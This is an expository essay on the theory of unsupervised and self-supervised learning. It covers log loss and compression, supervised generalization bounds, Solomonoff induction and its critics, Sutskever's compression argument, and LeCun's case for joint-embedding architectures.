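# Does unsupervised learning have a sound theoretical foundation, and do we understand how general learning works?

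## Learning without labels, and what a theory of it would have to show

Unsupervised learning is machine learning from data that nobody has labelled. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. In supervised learning, each example comes with a label that gives the right answer. For instance, a bank has records of 10,000 past loans, each labelled as repaid or defaulted, and wants a function that predicts the label for a new applicant. Without those labels, an unsupervised program could still use the borrowers' incomes, ages and loan sizes, and might sort the borrowers into four rough groups that nobody had defined beforehand. Self-supervised learning is unsupervised learning that makes its own prediction targets from the data. For example, a program could fit a function that predicts each borrower's income from the other columns, using the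 recorded income as the correct answer.

Self-supervised training is unsupervised learning in the broad sense, because no person supplies the answers. Usage varies, though, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as a third approach alongside supervised and unsupervised learning.

Language models get most of their abilities from self-supervised learning, in a long first stage called pretraining. The training data is a large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the tokens so far and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.8. The training program then looks up the token that actually comes next, computes a penalty that is small if the model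 gave that token a high probability, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this across the whole body of text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this objective as reducing language modelling to a series of classification problems over the vocabulary. Each problem is like one in supervised learning, except that the labels come from the order of the words in the text. A shorter stage of supervised fine-tuning follows, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes as further training on a smaller set of labelled instruction-response pairs.

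Unsupervised learning is attractive partly because data offers more to learn from than its labels do. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, pointed out that images, video and text are rich in internal structure, while the labels people attach to them are sparse. For example, people may label a whole photograph with one word, "dog". A network that learns only to name the animal can also discard the background, which a later task might need.

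### Three goals under one name

*Unsupervised Learning* (Ghahramani, 2004), from a lecture course, describes the goal of unsupervised learning as a model of the inputs "that can be used for reasoning, decision making, predicting things, communicating etc." This description covers at least three different goals.

One goal is to model the distribution of the data, which means working out how probable each possible observation is. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) give an exact version of this goal in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Given independent samples from an unknown source, the learner must build a sampler whose output distribution matches the source's to within an error fixed in advance. Another goal is to find hidden structure, such as groups among the borrowers or a few underlying factors that account for many measurements. The last is to help with downstream tasks,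 which the model will serve later and which its pretraining did not directly cover.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A sampler can produce perfectly lifelike loan records without revealing anything about how the source works inside, as Goldberg and colleagues note of samplers in general. The four groups might be useful to the bank's marketing department and still be a crude model of the distribution.

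Finding structure has the weakest footing of the three, because it lacks an agreed score. In the "Unsupervised Learning" chapter of their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) ran a standard rule-finding algorithm on questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area and got 6,288 rules. According to one rule, if a household speaks English, owns its home and has a professional or managerial occupation, then its income is at least $40,000. This was true in 80.8% of the cases that met the conditions. Nothing in the data settles which of the 6,288 rules are discoveries. In supervised learning, the expected error on new cases measures success, but without labels, Hastie and colleagues wrote, effectiveness "is a matter of opinion and cannot be verified directly."

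That judgement is too harsh for distribution modelling, which does have a score. In their NeurIPS tutorial *Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Graves and Ranzato (2018) called the choice of objective the central challenge of the subject. Their first answer was to "predict everything" in the data with a probabilistic model, which is usually scored by log loss.

### Log loss, entropy and codes

Suppose the weather in some town is sunny with probability 1/2, cloudy with probability 1/4 and rainy with probability 1/4, independently each day. A forecaster states a probability for each outcome and then pays log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecaster with the right probabilities pays 1 bit on sunny days and 2 bits on the others, so 1.5 bits on average. This average is the entropy of the weather:

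H(P) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x))

A second forecaster has swapped sun and rain, and believes in 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The average penalty is now ½·2 + ¼·2 + ¼·1 = 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits are the KL divergence from the true distribution P to the forecast Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

Average log loss is the sum of the entropy of the true distribution, which no forecaster can reduce, and the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast, which measures the forecaster's own error. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so lowering the average log loss brings the forecast closer to the truth.

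The same numbers come out of a different problem, sending the weather down a wire in as few binary digits as possible.

| Weather | True probability | Code for the true probabilities | Code for the swapped forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 11 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 10 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 11 | 0 |
| Average length | | 1.5 bits | 1.75 bits |

No codeword in either column is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream in only one way. The length of each codeword equals the log loss for that outcome. A thousand days of weather take about 1,500 bits with the good code and 1,750 with the bad one. Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy. Conversely, a codeword of length ℓ corresponds to a forecast of probability 2^(−ℓ).

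Real probabilities are rarely powers of two. A token with probability 0.8 has a log loss of 0.32 bits, but a codeword must be a whole number of bits long. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by coding the whole sequence at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives sun the first half, cloud the next quarter and rain the last. If the first day is sunny, it keeps the interval from 0 to 1/2 and divides that in the same proportions. A second sunny day leaves 0 to 1/4, and rain on the third day leaves 3/16 to 1/4. The width of this final interval, 1/16, is the probability of the sequence, and four binary digits, 0011, are enough to identify the interval. If the arithmetic is exact, the code for any sequence is at most two bits longer than its total log loss, however long the sequence is. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) therefore concludes that current training methods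 for language models already use a maximum-compression objective.

The receiver needs the model too, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, strictly speaking, the bits that describe its parameters count towards the message. Those bits matter little when the model compresses a very large volume of data, but using a million-bit model to save 250 bits on a thousand days of weather would make the total message much longer.

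### What supervised learning guarantees

The equivalence of prediction and compression is exact, but it covers only a model's score on given data and does not show how the model will do on new data. For supervised learning, a well-known result addresses generalization to new data, and it is short enough to derive in full.

Take a single function h, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and n labelled examples that come independently from one distribution. Score 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Let train(h) be the average score on the n examples and test(h) the expected score on a new example from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far a sample average can stray from its mean:

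P[test(h) − train(h) ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²)

This is the mathematics of estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. Learning is harder, because the learner picks h after seeing the data, and picks it because it fits them well. An example adapted from Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, shows how an h picked this way can fit the data perfectly and still predict badly. A college has 2n students, and a coin toss decides whether each one passes. The learner may choose any list of passes and fails, of which there are 2^(2n). After n random draws, some list fits every result seen, so its training error is zero. But at least half the students have not been drawn, and the learner can only guess their results, so the list's expected error on a new draw is at least 1/4.

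The remedy is to make the guarantee cover every function in the class at once. If the class has M members, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading training score is no more than the sum of the separate chances. That is the union bound, and it gives

P[some h has test(h) − train(h) ≥ ε] ≤ M·e^(−2nε²)

Set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then satisfies

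test(h) ≤ train(h) + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Since this holds for all of them together, it holds for whichever one the learner picks, by whatever method.

If a million bits are enough to describe any function in the class, then M is at most 2^1,000,000 and ln M is at most about 693,000. A failure probability of 1% adds only 4.6. With 100 million labelled examples, the quantity under the root is about 693,000 divided by 200 million, or 0.0035, and its square root is 0.059. A function that errs on 3% of the training examples will therefore err on at most about 9% of new ones. Goldberg and colleagues prove a much tighter bound for the case where some function in the class fits the training data perfectly. The error of that function is then at most (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n, or about 0.7% here. In the college example, the general formula's bound on the gap is at least 0.83, which is too loose to be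 useful.

The number of functions matters only through its logarithm, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one of them. This is a second link between learning and compression, because a short rule that fits many examples is unlikely to fit them by luck.

The theorem requires independent examples, a loss within known limits, and a class of functions fixed before the data arrive. Most importantly, training and test data must come from the same distribution. The theorem gives no guarantee to a bank that learns from loans made in a boom and then lends in a recession, because Hoeffding's inequality compares a sample only with the distribution that produced it. Even where the conditions hold, the bound limits only the gap between training and test error, so someone still has to find a function with low training error. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that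 bounds of this family can be valid but numerically loose for large networks that fit their training data exactly.

### Where the guarantee stops

Much of this applies to pretraining, because next-token prediction is classification in which the text itself supplies the labels, but two changes are needed. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the examples would have to come from separate documents. Log loss also has no upper limit, so the model's probabilities need a minimum. If that minimum is one in a million, the loss stays below 20 bits, and the gap of 0.059 in the worked example becomes about 1.2 bits per token. This bound is weak, but it gives the same kind of guarantee, that low loss on the training text carries over to new text from the same source.

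People who use a language model usually want a correct answer or a working program. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) notes that the next-token objective rewards predicting the observed text, not truth or obedience to instructions. If most pages that mention some battle give the wrong date, the best possible predictor puts most of its probability on the wrong date.

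Averages can also hide failures. Suppose one sentence in a million states the dose of a drug, and a model gives the right dose a probability a thousand times too low. Each such sentence adds about 10 bits to the total loss. Averaged over all the sentences, that is 0.00001 bits per sentence, too little to notice on a training curve even though the model is useless to a pharmacist.

Good prediction does guarantee some accuracy on other questions. Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(KL/2), with KL in natural-log units, so a divergence of 0.02 keeps every such probability within 0.1 of the truth. But KL divergence adds up along a sequence. At 0.02 per token, a 1,000-token document has a divergence of 20, and the bound becomes 3.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The divergence also can't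 be determined from a training run, because the measured loss includes the entropy of the text, which nobody knows exactly.

A theorem about unsupervised learning for downstream tasks must assume something about how the training data relate to those tasks. Otherwise the unlabelled data could be a record of coin tosses, and even a perfect model of the tosses would not help with the tasks. The supervised theorem needs no such assumption, because its training data are already examples of the task.

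### Four tests and three views

"Foundation" is a loose word, and people who disagree about whether unsupervised learning has one often have different standards in mind. Four requirements, all suggested by the supervised case, make the question more definite:

1. The theory states a goal, clearly enough that people could agree on whether a system had reached it.
2. It gives a guarantee for a method that someone can actually run.
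3. Its assumptions are ones that people can check on real data.
4. It yields predictions in advance, which experiments then confirm.

The finite-class theory of supervised learning meets these demanding requirements fairly well. Its goal is low error on new cases from the same source. For some classes, there is a fast learning method as well as a guarantee. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of linear threshold functions, which take a weighted vote of the inputs. Linear programming efficiently finds one that fits the data whenever one exists. The designer chooses the size of the class, and labelled examples held back from training directly test the predicted limit on the gap. The assumption that past and future cases share a distribution is harder to check, because past data can never establish that the future will resemble them. For large networks, the theory is weakest at prediction,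 because a very loose limit rules out very little.

Researchers hold roughly three views on the theory of unsupervised learning. Some think the essential mathematics has existed for decades in Bayesian inference, compression theory and Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all programs that fit the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Others reply that there is still no settled account of what unsupervised learning is meant to achieve, or why it helps with tasks the model wasn't trained on. A third group expects understanding to come from experiments. They think a science is already forming around measured regularities such as scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's loss falls as its parameters, data or computing power grow.

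## The view that the mathematics of general learning is already known

In a 2015 online exchange, the programmer Jacob Cannell wrote that "we have the math figured out." Cannell argued that general learning is some form of Bayesian inference, and that the hard part is scaling it up efficiently. On this view, supervised and unsupervised learning differ only slightly, since a label is just another thing to predict.

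A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one a weight, its prior probability, before seeing any data. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation. It predicts by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses in proportion to their current weights.

Suppose a device prints 0s and 1s, and the learner considers three hypotheses: the device always prints 0 (weight 1/4), it alternates starting with 0 (weight 1/4), or it tosses a fair coin (weight 1/2). The weighted average of their forecasts gives a 3/4 probability that the first symbol is 0. Two 0s in a row rule out alternation, and the probability of another 0 is then 5/6. After ten 0s it is 0.999. If the device prints 0 forever, the total log loss never exceeds 2 bits, because the average gives a run of 0s of any length a probability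 of at least 1/4, the starting weight of "always 0".

But if the device repeats the pattern 001, only the coin hypothesis fits the data after the third symbol. The learner then gives each possible next symbol a probability of 1/2 forever, despite the pattern. A general learner therefore needs a list of hypotheses that leaves out as little as possible, and a sensible way to weight them.

### Every program as a hypothesis

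Ray Solomonoff's answer was to use every computer program. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed weighting sequences by the lengths of the programs that produce them on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. This idea led to a general measure of complexity, which Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin also reached independently. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine U output x:

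K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. The shortest program that prints a typical string of 1,000 random digits has to contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits.

A source of data, such as a biased coin or a weather system, also has a complexity, K(source), which is the length of the shortest program that generates its output. The program can use random bits if the source involves chance. The universal prior gives each source the weight 2^(−K(source)). A source whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and each extra bit halves the weight. As with the codewords for the weather, no program is the beginning of another, so Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1, as prior probabilities must.

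Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter defend this prior in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) as a combination of two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the data, so every computable source gets some weight. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simple theories, so sources with short programs get more. They argue that the list leaves out almost nothing of interest, because every model scientists use follows precise rules that a program could carry out.

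### Solomonoff's theorem

The 1964 paper contained few rigorous results, and Solomonoff published the main theorem in 1978. Hutter gives a short derivation in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. Let P be the true source, and let ξ be the weighted average over all computable sources Q:

ξ(x) = Σ w(Q)·Q(x)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as its term for the true source:

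ξ(x) ≥ w(P)·P(x)

This property is called dominance. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, another paper by Hutter, names it as the central ingredient of the proof. The rest is rearrangement. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

ln(P(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w(P))

This holds for every sequence x, so it also holds on average over the sequences of length n that P produces. That average is the KL divergence from P to ξ over whole sequences. The log probability of a sequence is the sum of the log probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. The divergence over whole sequences is therefore the sum of the expected divergences at each step. The limit on the right doesn't depend on n, so it covers an endless sequence. With w(P) = 2^(−K(P)), the result is

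Σ E[KL divergence at step t] ≤ K(P)·ln 2

The factor ln 2 only converts bits into natural-log units. In bits, the total loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true source by at most K(P).

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is therefore at most 1,000 bits. Averaged over a million symbols, that is no more than 0.001 bits per symbol, and the average keeps falling as the sequence gets longer. When the sequence involves no chance, the number of wrong guesses is also limited. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), puts it at no more than about 1.4 times the program's length, or roughly 1,400 here, however long the sequence continues.

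This guarantee requires much weaker assumptions than the supervised one. The observations don't have to be independent, and the future doesn't have to resemble the past in any simple way. If a short program describes an economy that moves from boom to recession, that economy is one of the hypotheses. However, the theorem limits the total loss but not when it occurs. For example, a short program can print a million 0s and then switch to 1s. Most of the learner's loss may come at the switch, and the limit on the total gives little protection to anyone relying on the predictions at that moment.

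Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a version of the theorem that doesn't assume a true source. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in its pool by at most log₂(1/w), where w is that predictor's starting weight. Suppose the predictor is a language model with a billion 16-bit parameters, so that its program is about 16 billion bits long. Over 10 trillion tokens, its average loss could be lower than the universal mixture's by at most 0.0016 bits per token.

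The guarantee extends beyond log loss. Suppose each decision has a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on what the source produces next. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds that of the best decision-maker who knows P by at most √(2·K(P)·ln 2), which is about 37 for the 1,000-bit source. If that decision-maker's total expected loss is 1,000,000, the mixture's is at most about 1,076,000. So a universal predictor would also make good choices, at least when the next observation determines how good they were.

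No computer can calculate ξ exactly, and defenders of this view treat it as an ideal for real methods to approximate. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes how ordinary training could approach such an ideal without anyone writing down a prior. If each training text comes from a source drawn at random with fixed probabilities, the true distribution of the texts is a mixture of those sources, and expected log loss is lowest when the model equals that mixture. A perfectly trained model would therefore behave like a Bayesian. As it processed the first page of a document, its predictions would shift towards the sources that could have produced that page, although its parameters stayed fixed. Its prior would be based on how often each source appears in the training data, not on the lengths of the sources' programs.

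### Minimum description length

A learner who can't average over all programs can pick one good model instead. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, picks the model that gives the shortest total message: the bits that describe the model plus the bits that describe the data with the model's help. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, connect this two-part message to Kolmogorov complexity. For any model M,

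K(data) ≤ K(M) + (log loss of M on the data) + constant

Suppose it rained on 100 of the last 1,000 days. A fair-coin model takes almost no bits to describe, but encoding the data with it takes 1,000 bits. A model with a 10% chance of rain reduces that to 469 bits, plus about 10 to state the number of wet days. A model with a separate chance for each day of the week needs about 50 bits for its seven numbers, so it is better than the 10% model only if it shortens the encoded data by more than 40 bits. A model that lists the wet days leaves nothing to encode, but the list takes about 460 bits, so it captures no pattern beyond the overall frequency. The principle therefore discourages memorisation without requiring held-out test data.

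Large neural networks can do well on this measure if the message leaves out their parameters, which take up many bits. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (Wan, 2025) describes a way to do this that goes back to earlier work on compression software. The sender and receiver start with the same training code and random seed. The network predicts the first token, the sender encodes the actual token using that prediction, and both sides then train their copies of the network on it. They repeat this for every token, and their copies stay identical. The message contains the training code and the encoded tokens. Its length is roughly the loss summed over the whole of training, so a network that learns quickly compresses well, however large it is.

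Pan and colleagues also drew testable predictions from the two-part message. A model with limited capacity should first store the patterns that save the most bits, such as grammar, then common facts, then rarer ones. They trained models of several sizes on synthetic facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The smaller models learned only the most frequent facts, and models of each size failed to learn facts below a certain frequency. This fits the compression view, although they built the dataset to match their theory. Their detailed predictions also relied on a specific model of how text arises, since nobody can compute K.

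### Sutskever's argument from compression

Solomonoff's theorem is about predicting a single sequence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same ideas to pretraining in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* briefly summarizes the talk. Sutskever began with the puzzle of why training a program on one objective helps with a different objective that people care about.

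Sutskever began with a special case in which unlabelled data clearly can replace labels. Suppose X is a collection of English text and Y a collection of French text, with no translations linking them. The task is to find a function f that turns English sentences into text with the same distribution as the French. In high dimensions this requirement is a severe constraint and may almost determine f. A substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, can be broken the same way. There are about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but nearly all of them turn a long coded message into gibberish, so the statistics of English can reveal the right one. Sutskever called this method distribution matching and admitted that the setup was somewhat artificial.

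Let X be any unlabelled dataset and Y any dataset for the task that matters. A good compressor should need no more bits for the two files joined than for the two files separately. If X alone takes 8 million bits, Y alone takes 1 million, and the joined file takes 8.3 million, then the compressor has saved 0.7 million bits by using structure the two files share to predict part of Y from X.

Sutskever then defined success in terms of regret, meaning how much better some other method could have done. An algorithm with low regret has extracted nearly all the help that X can give with Y. If X is noise, it may give no help, but then no other method could have benefited from it either. This guarantee is weaker than the one for supervised learning.

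Kolmogorov complexity gives the lowest regret possible. For any compressor C, a program can output Y by containing C's decompressor and the compressed file. The length of the shortest program that outputs Y, written K(Y), is therefore at most the length of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor, plus a constant. The same argument applies to K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X as input, so no compressor with access to X can beat K(Y|X) by more than roughly the length of its own code. Sutskever presented K(Y|X) as the solution to unsupervised learning, except that nobody can compute it.

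*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post that reconstructs the talk, gives an example with images. Let X be a large set of unlabelled pictures and Y the labels of a smaller set. Suppose the best classifier is a network with 10 million parameters of 16 bits each. Without X, a program that listed every parameter would need 160 million bits to do so. With X, the program can use short code to train most of the network on the unlabelled pictures. It then has to list only a final layer of perhaps 5,000 parameters, or 80,000 bits, plus a correction for the labels it still gets wrong.

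In practice, a network can't take a huge dataset as input in the way K(Y|X) requires, but it can train on one. Sutskever therefore argued that compressing everything together is almost as good. This rests on a theorem called the symmetry of information:

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + O(log K(X,Y))

One direction is easy, because a program can produce X and then use it to produce Y. The other takes a counting argument. Let n be K(X,Y), and list all pairs of strings with complexity at most n. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) of them. Suppose X appears in about 2^m of these pairs. Given X, we can identify Y by its position among the strings paired with X, which takes about m bits. At most about 2^(n−m) strings can appear in that many pairs, so identifying X among them takes about n − m bits. Together the two descriptions take about n bits, plus logarithmic terms for stating n and m. For a trillion-bit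 joint program, the logarithm is only about 40.

An optimal joint compressor therefore wastes almost nothing on Y, but a nearly optimal one can fail on Y completely. If the best joint program for X and Y is a trillion bits long, a compressor within 0.001% of the optimum may still use 10 million bits too many. If Y is only a million bits long, the compressor could have learned nothing about it. Li and Teng prove a related result for prediction. If a model's expected log loss is within η bits of the Bayesian mixture's, its extra squared error, averaged over sources, is at most about 0.7η. On a single source with prior weight w, the extra error can be of order η/w, which is about a million times η for a source with a 20-bit program. A model can therefore have excellent average loss and still fail on a rare task, and the symmetry of information doesn't prevent this.

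The last step linked the ideal to neural networks. A network is a circuit, and a circuit is a small computer, so gradient descent on its parameters is a kind of search through programs. Larger networks can express more programs and should come closer to the Kolmogorov compressor. Sutskever used this idea to explain why researchers rarely find a better architecture. The old network can usually simulate the new one easily, so the new one brings little improvement unless the old design has a bottleneck. Earlier recurrent networks, for instance, had to fit everything they had read into a small internal state, and transformers removed that limit.

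This step is an analogy that no theorem supports. Gradient descent may not find a short program even if the network can express it. The blog post argues that the success of trained networks on new data suggests that the search works reasonably well. That is fair evidence if we already believe that short programs generalise, but it can't also be independent evidence for that belief.

Sutskever conceded several limits. GPT models don't test the theory well, because their behaviour can be explained more simply by their learning which text tends to follow which on the internet. As more direct support, he cited a 2020 OpenAI experiment on images, in which next-pixel prediction produced features useful for classification. The theory also fails to explain linear representations. Researchers can often tell cats from dogs, for example, using a simple weighted sum of a network's internal values. Nothing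 in Kolmogorov complexity favours this arrangement, because a program that scrambled its internal values by some simple reversible rule would make the same predictions and be only slightly longer.

### The choice of universal machine

K depends on the machine that runs the programs, much as the length of a text depends on its language. The invariance theorem limits how much K can differ between machines. If machine U can run an interpreter for machine V, then the K of any data on U is at most its K on V plus the length of the interpreter. That length is the same for all data, but it can be large.

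Suppose a source has a 1,000-bit program on V, and U needs a million-bit interpreter to run V's programs. If U has no shorter program for the source, the guarantee for a learner that uses U is 1,001,000 bits. Over a million binary symbols, that is 1.001 bits per symbol. Always forecasting 1/2 loses exactly 1 bit per symbol, so the guarantee is worthless at that length. Over a billion symbols, it is about 0.001 bits per symbol, so the interpreter's length hardly matters.

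In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) shows how the choice of programming language can reverse a forecast. In an ordinary language, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s followed by 1s. But someone could design a language in which the second pattern is a basic instruction and the first takes a long program. After ten 0s, a learner using that language would predict a 1. Neth argues that without a principled reason to reject such a language, we can't use the theory to conclude that the next symbol will probably be 0.

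Rathmanner and Hutter reply that only an absurdly biased machine would behave like this. They propose a "short compiler" assumption, which counts a machine as natural if there is a short interpreter for it on some agreed reference machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on the reference machine, that choosing the "most natural" one would be circular, and that the issue remains one of the field's outstanding problems. Another reply is that, with enough data, the forecasts from any two universal priors converge with probability 1. Leike notes in his thesis that induction succeeds in the long run even with terrible choices of machine. Neth objects that computable approximations don't always converge.

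How much the choice of machine matters depends on the amount of data. As Sterkenburg points out, if two machines are fixed first and the data then grow, the difference in complexity per symbol vanishes. If the data are fixed first, someone can choose two machines that assign them complexities differing by any amount. Pretraining is closer to the first situation, since a difference of a million bits is negligible when spread over 10 trillion tokens. A new task with five examples is closer to the second. Approximation also makes the problem worse. Li and Teng bound the average extra error from a change of machine by a multiple of c + 4^c·η, where c is the largest difference in program lengths between the two machines and η is the approximation error. When c is only 10 bits, 4^c is about a million.

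The data might also help to choose the machine. The standard theory predicts one sequence and has no natural place for a training set. Joining the training texts into one long sequence can add patterns that aren't in the texts, such as alphabetical order. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) instead puts weights on all universal machines and updates them on the training set, so that the average excess error falls to zero as the dataset grows. This is an appealing picture of pretraining, in which the data supply the prior for later tasks. But Young proves that the method yields exactly the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, so the original choice of machine remains, as a choice of starting weights over machines.

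### Whether the theorem justifies Occam's razor

In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued against universal methods of prediction, targeting Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Given any computable method, we can construct a sequence by running the method and always choosing a next symbol to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, yet the method loses at least 1 bit on every symbol. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's mixture escapes the argument only because it isn't computable.

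Tom Sterkenburg has developed the attack over the past decade, with Occam's razor as a main target. He disputes the argument that, because the universal prior favours short programs and provably predicts well, a preference for simplicity leads to good prediction. The derivation above never used simplicity, since dominance requires only that the true source have some weight above zero. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that mixing over all the hypotheses with any computable set of positive weights gives the same class of predictors, whether or not those weights appear to favour short programs. (The hypotheses include some defective probability distributions, whose total falls short of 1.) These predictors are reliable because they dominate every computable source, and it is unclear what the razor adds. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg concluded that the real assumption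 is effectiveness, meaning roughly that a computable process generates the data. In *Universal prediction* (2018), he went further and argued that the idea of simplicity as compressibility is itself problematic.

Defenders partly answer this by pointing out that weights must add up to at most 1, so at most 1,024 hypotheses can each have a weight of 1/1,024 or more. Because there are infinitely many programs, any prior must give almost all of the long ones tiny weights. Rathmanner and Hutter add that any other reasonable prior yields roughly the same guarantee as the universal one, or a weaker one. A learner who favours short programs therefore loses little, whatever the source turns out to be.

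That is a good reason to use the universal prior, but it doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. It would hold equally well in a world where complicated explanations were usually right. It also can't settle how to weight the hypotheses when there is little data, because which programs are simple depends on the machine. Any universal mixture will eventually learn to predict any computable source, but how soon depends on its starting weights, which are set by the choice of machine and not by the theorem.

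## The view that unsupervised learning lacks a foundation

In the mid-2010s Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, said of unsupervised learning that "we don't even have good principles to base it on" (CIO, *Intelligent machines part 3*). He thought that the mathematics had not been figured out, and that none of the many principles researchers had proposed was the answer yet.

LeCun made an exception for word2vec, a Google program that learned useful numerical descriptions of words from unlabelled text. He thought it worked because only a few words are likely to follow a given passage, while a second of video can continue in infinitely many ways. Programs that predicted the next frame tended to produce a blurred average of the possibilities. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the single picture with the lowest expected squared error shows a faint ball on each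 side. LeCun still suspected that prediction was the right principle. In 2016, according to The Register's *Facebook's AI boss is on a mission to end spoon-fed machine intelligence*, he was determined to find unsupervised methods that worked for vision.

### LeCun's position today

LeCun has since left Meta and started a company called AMI. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models useful but doesn't expect them to lead to real intelligence. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun admitted to being surprised that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text. His explanation has barely changed. A model can list a probability for every word in a vocabulary, but a distribution over all possible video frames is "mathematically intractable." In the slides for his lecture *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he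 advises researchers to abandon both generative models, which predict the data in full detail, and probabilistic models.

A model that predicts one pixel value at a time, like the one in OpenAI's 2020 experiment, gives every image an exact probability, so "intractable" is too strong if it means that nobody can write such a distribution down. The objection is more convincing when applied to what log loss rewards. Suppose a short video takes 10 million bits to encode, and one of those bits records whether a cup falls off a table. Predicting the cup perfectly saves one bit, while modelling the carpet's texture 0.01% better saves 1,000.

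LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns each of two related views, such as two crops of one photograph, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embedding of one view predictable from the embedding of the other, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details. But an encoder that returns the same numbers for every input also makes prediction trivial. This failure is called collapse, and a JEPA needs an extra rule to prevent it.

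For years researchers chose that rule by trial and error. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compared the process to Whac-A-Mole and blamed a lack of theory for "ad-hoc R&D". They proposed that the embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

Part of Balestriero and LeCun's argument concerns a linear probe, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the embedding has two directions whose strengths add up to 2, and the penalty is 1. The probe recovers a fraction s/(s + 1) of a target that lies along a direction of strength s. If both strengths are 1, it recovers half of any target. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, it recovers 66% of a target along the strong direction but only 9% of one along the weak direction. Equal strengths are therefore the safest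 choice for someone who doesn't know the downstream task. For some kinds of nonlinear probe, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the Gaussian is the unique optimum.

This guarantee does cover unknown tasks, but the linear comparison assumes that both embeddings contain the same information. What the encoder keeps depends on which pairs of views it trains on, and designers choose those pairs using prior knowledge of the data. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) went further and proved that the method recovers the hidden variables behind the data, up to a rotation. Their proof assumes that these variables are independent and Gaussian and change in a particular way between views.

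Balestriero and LeCun applied the approach to text in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026). They called next-token prediction "a remarkably inefficient route" to representations that match those of image models. On the same texts, a JEPA trained on pairs of descriptions of one scene needed 42 times fewer samples to match image models equally well. They also proved that JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, when each training pair shows one scene. *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, lists the idealised conditions behind the proof, including a finite world and perfect training. The proof also requires the best solution to be unique up to rotation, which has not been proved for the objective used in the experiments. Their 109-million-parameter model matched image models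 better than language models of up to 72 billion parameters did, but most of its training text came from an automatic captioner that itself relied on an image model. A close match with image models also does not show that a model can answer questions or write programs.

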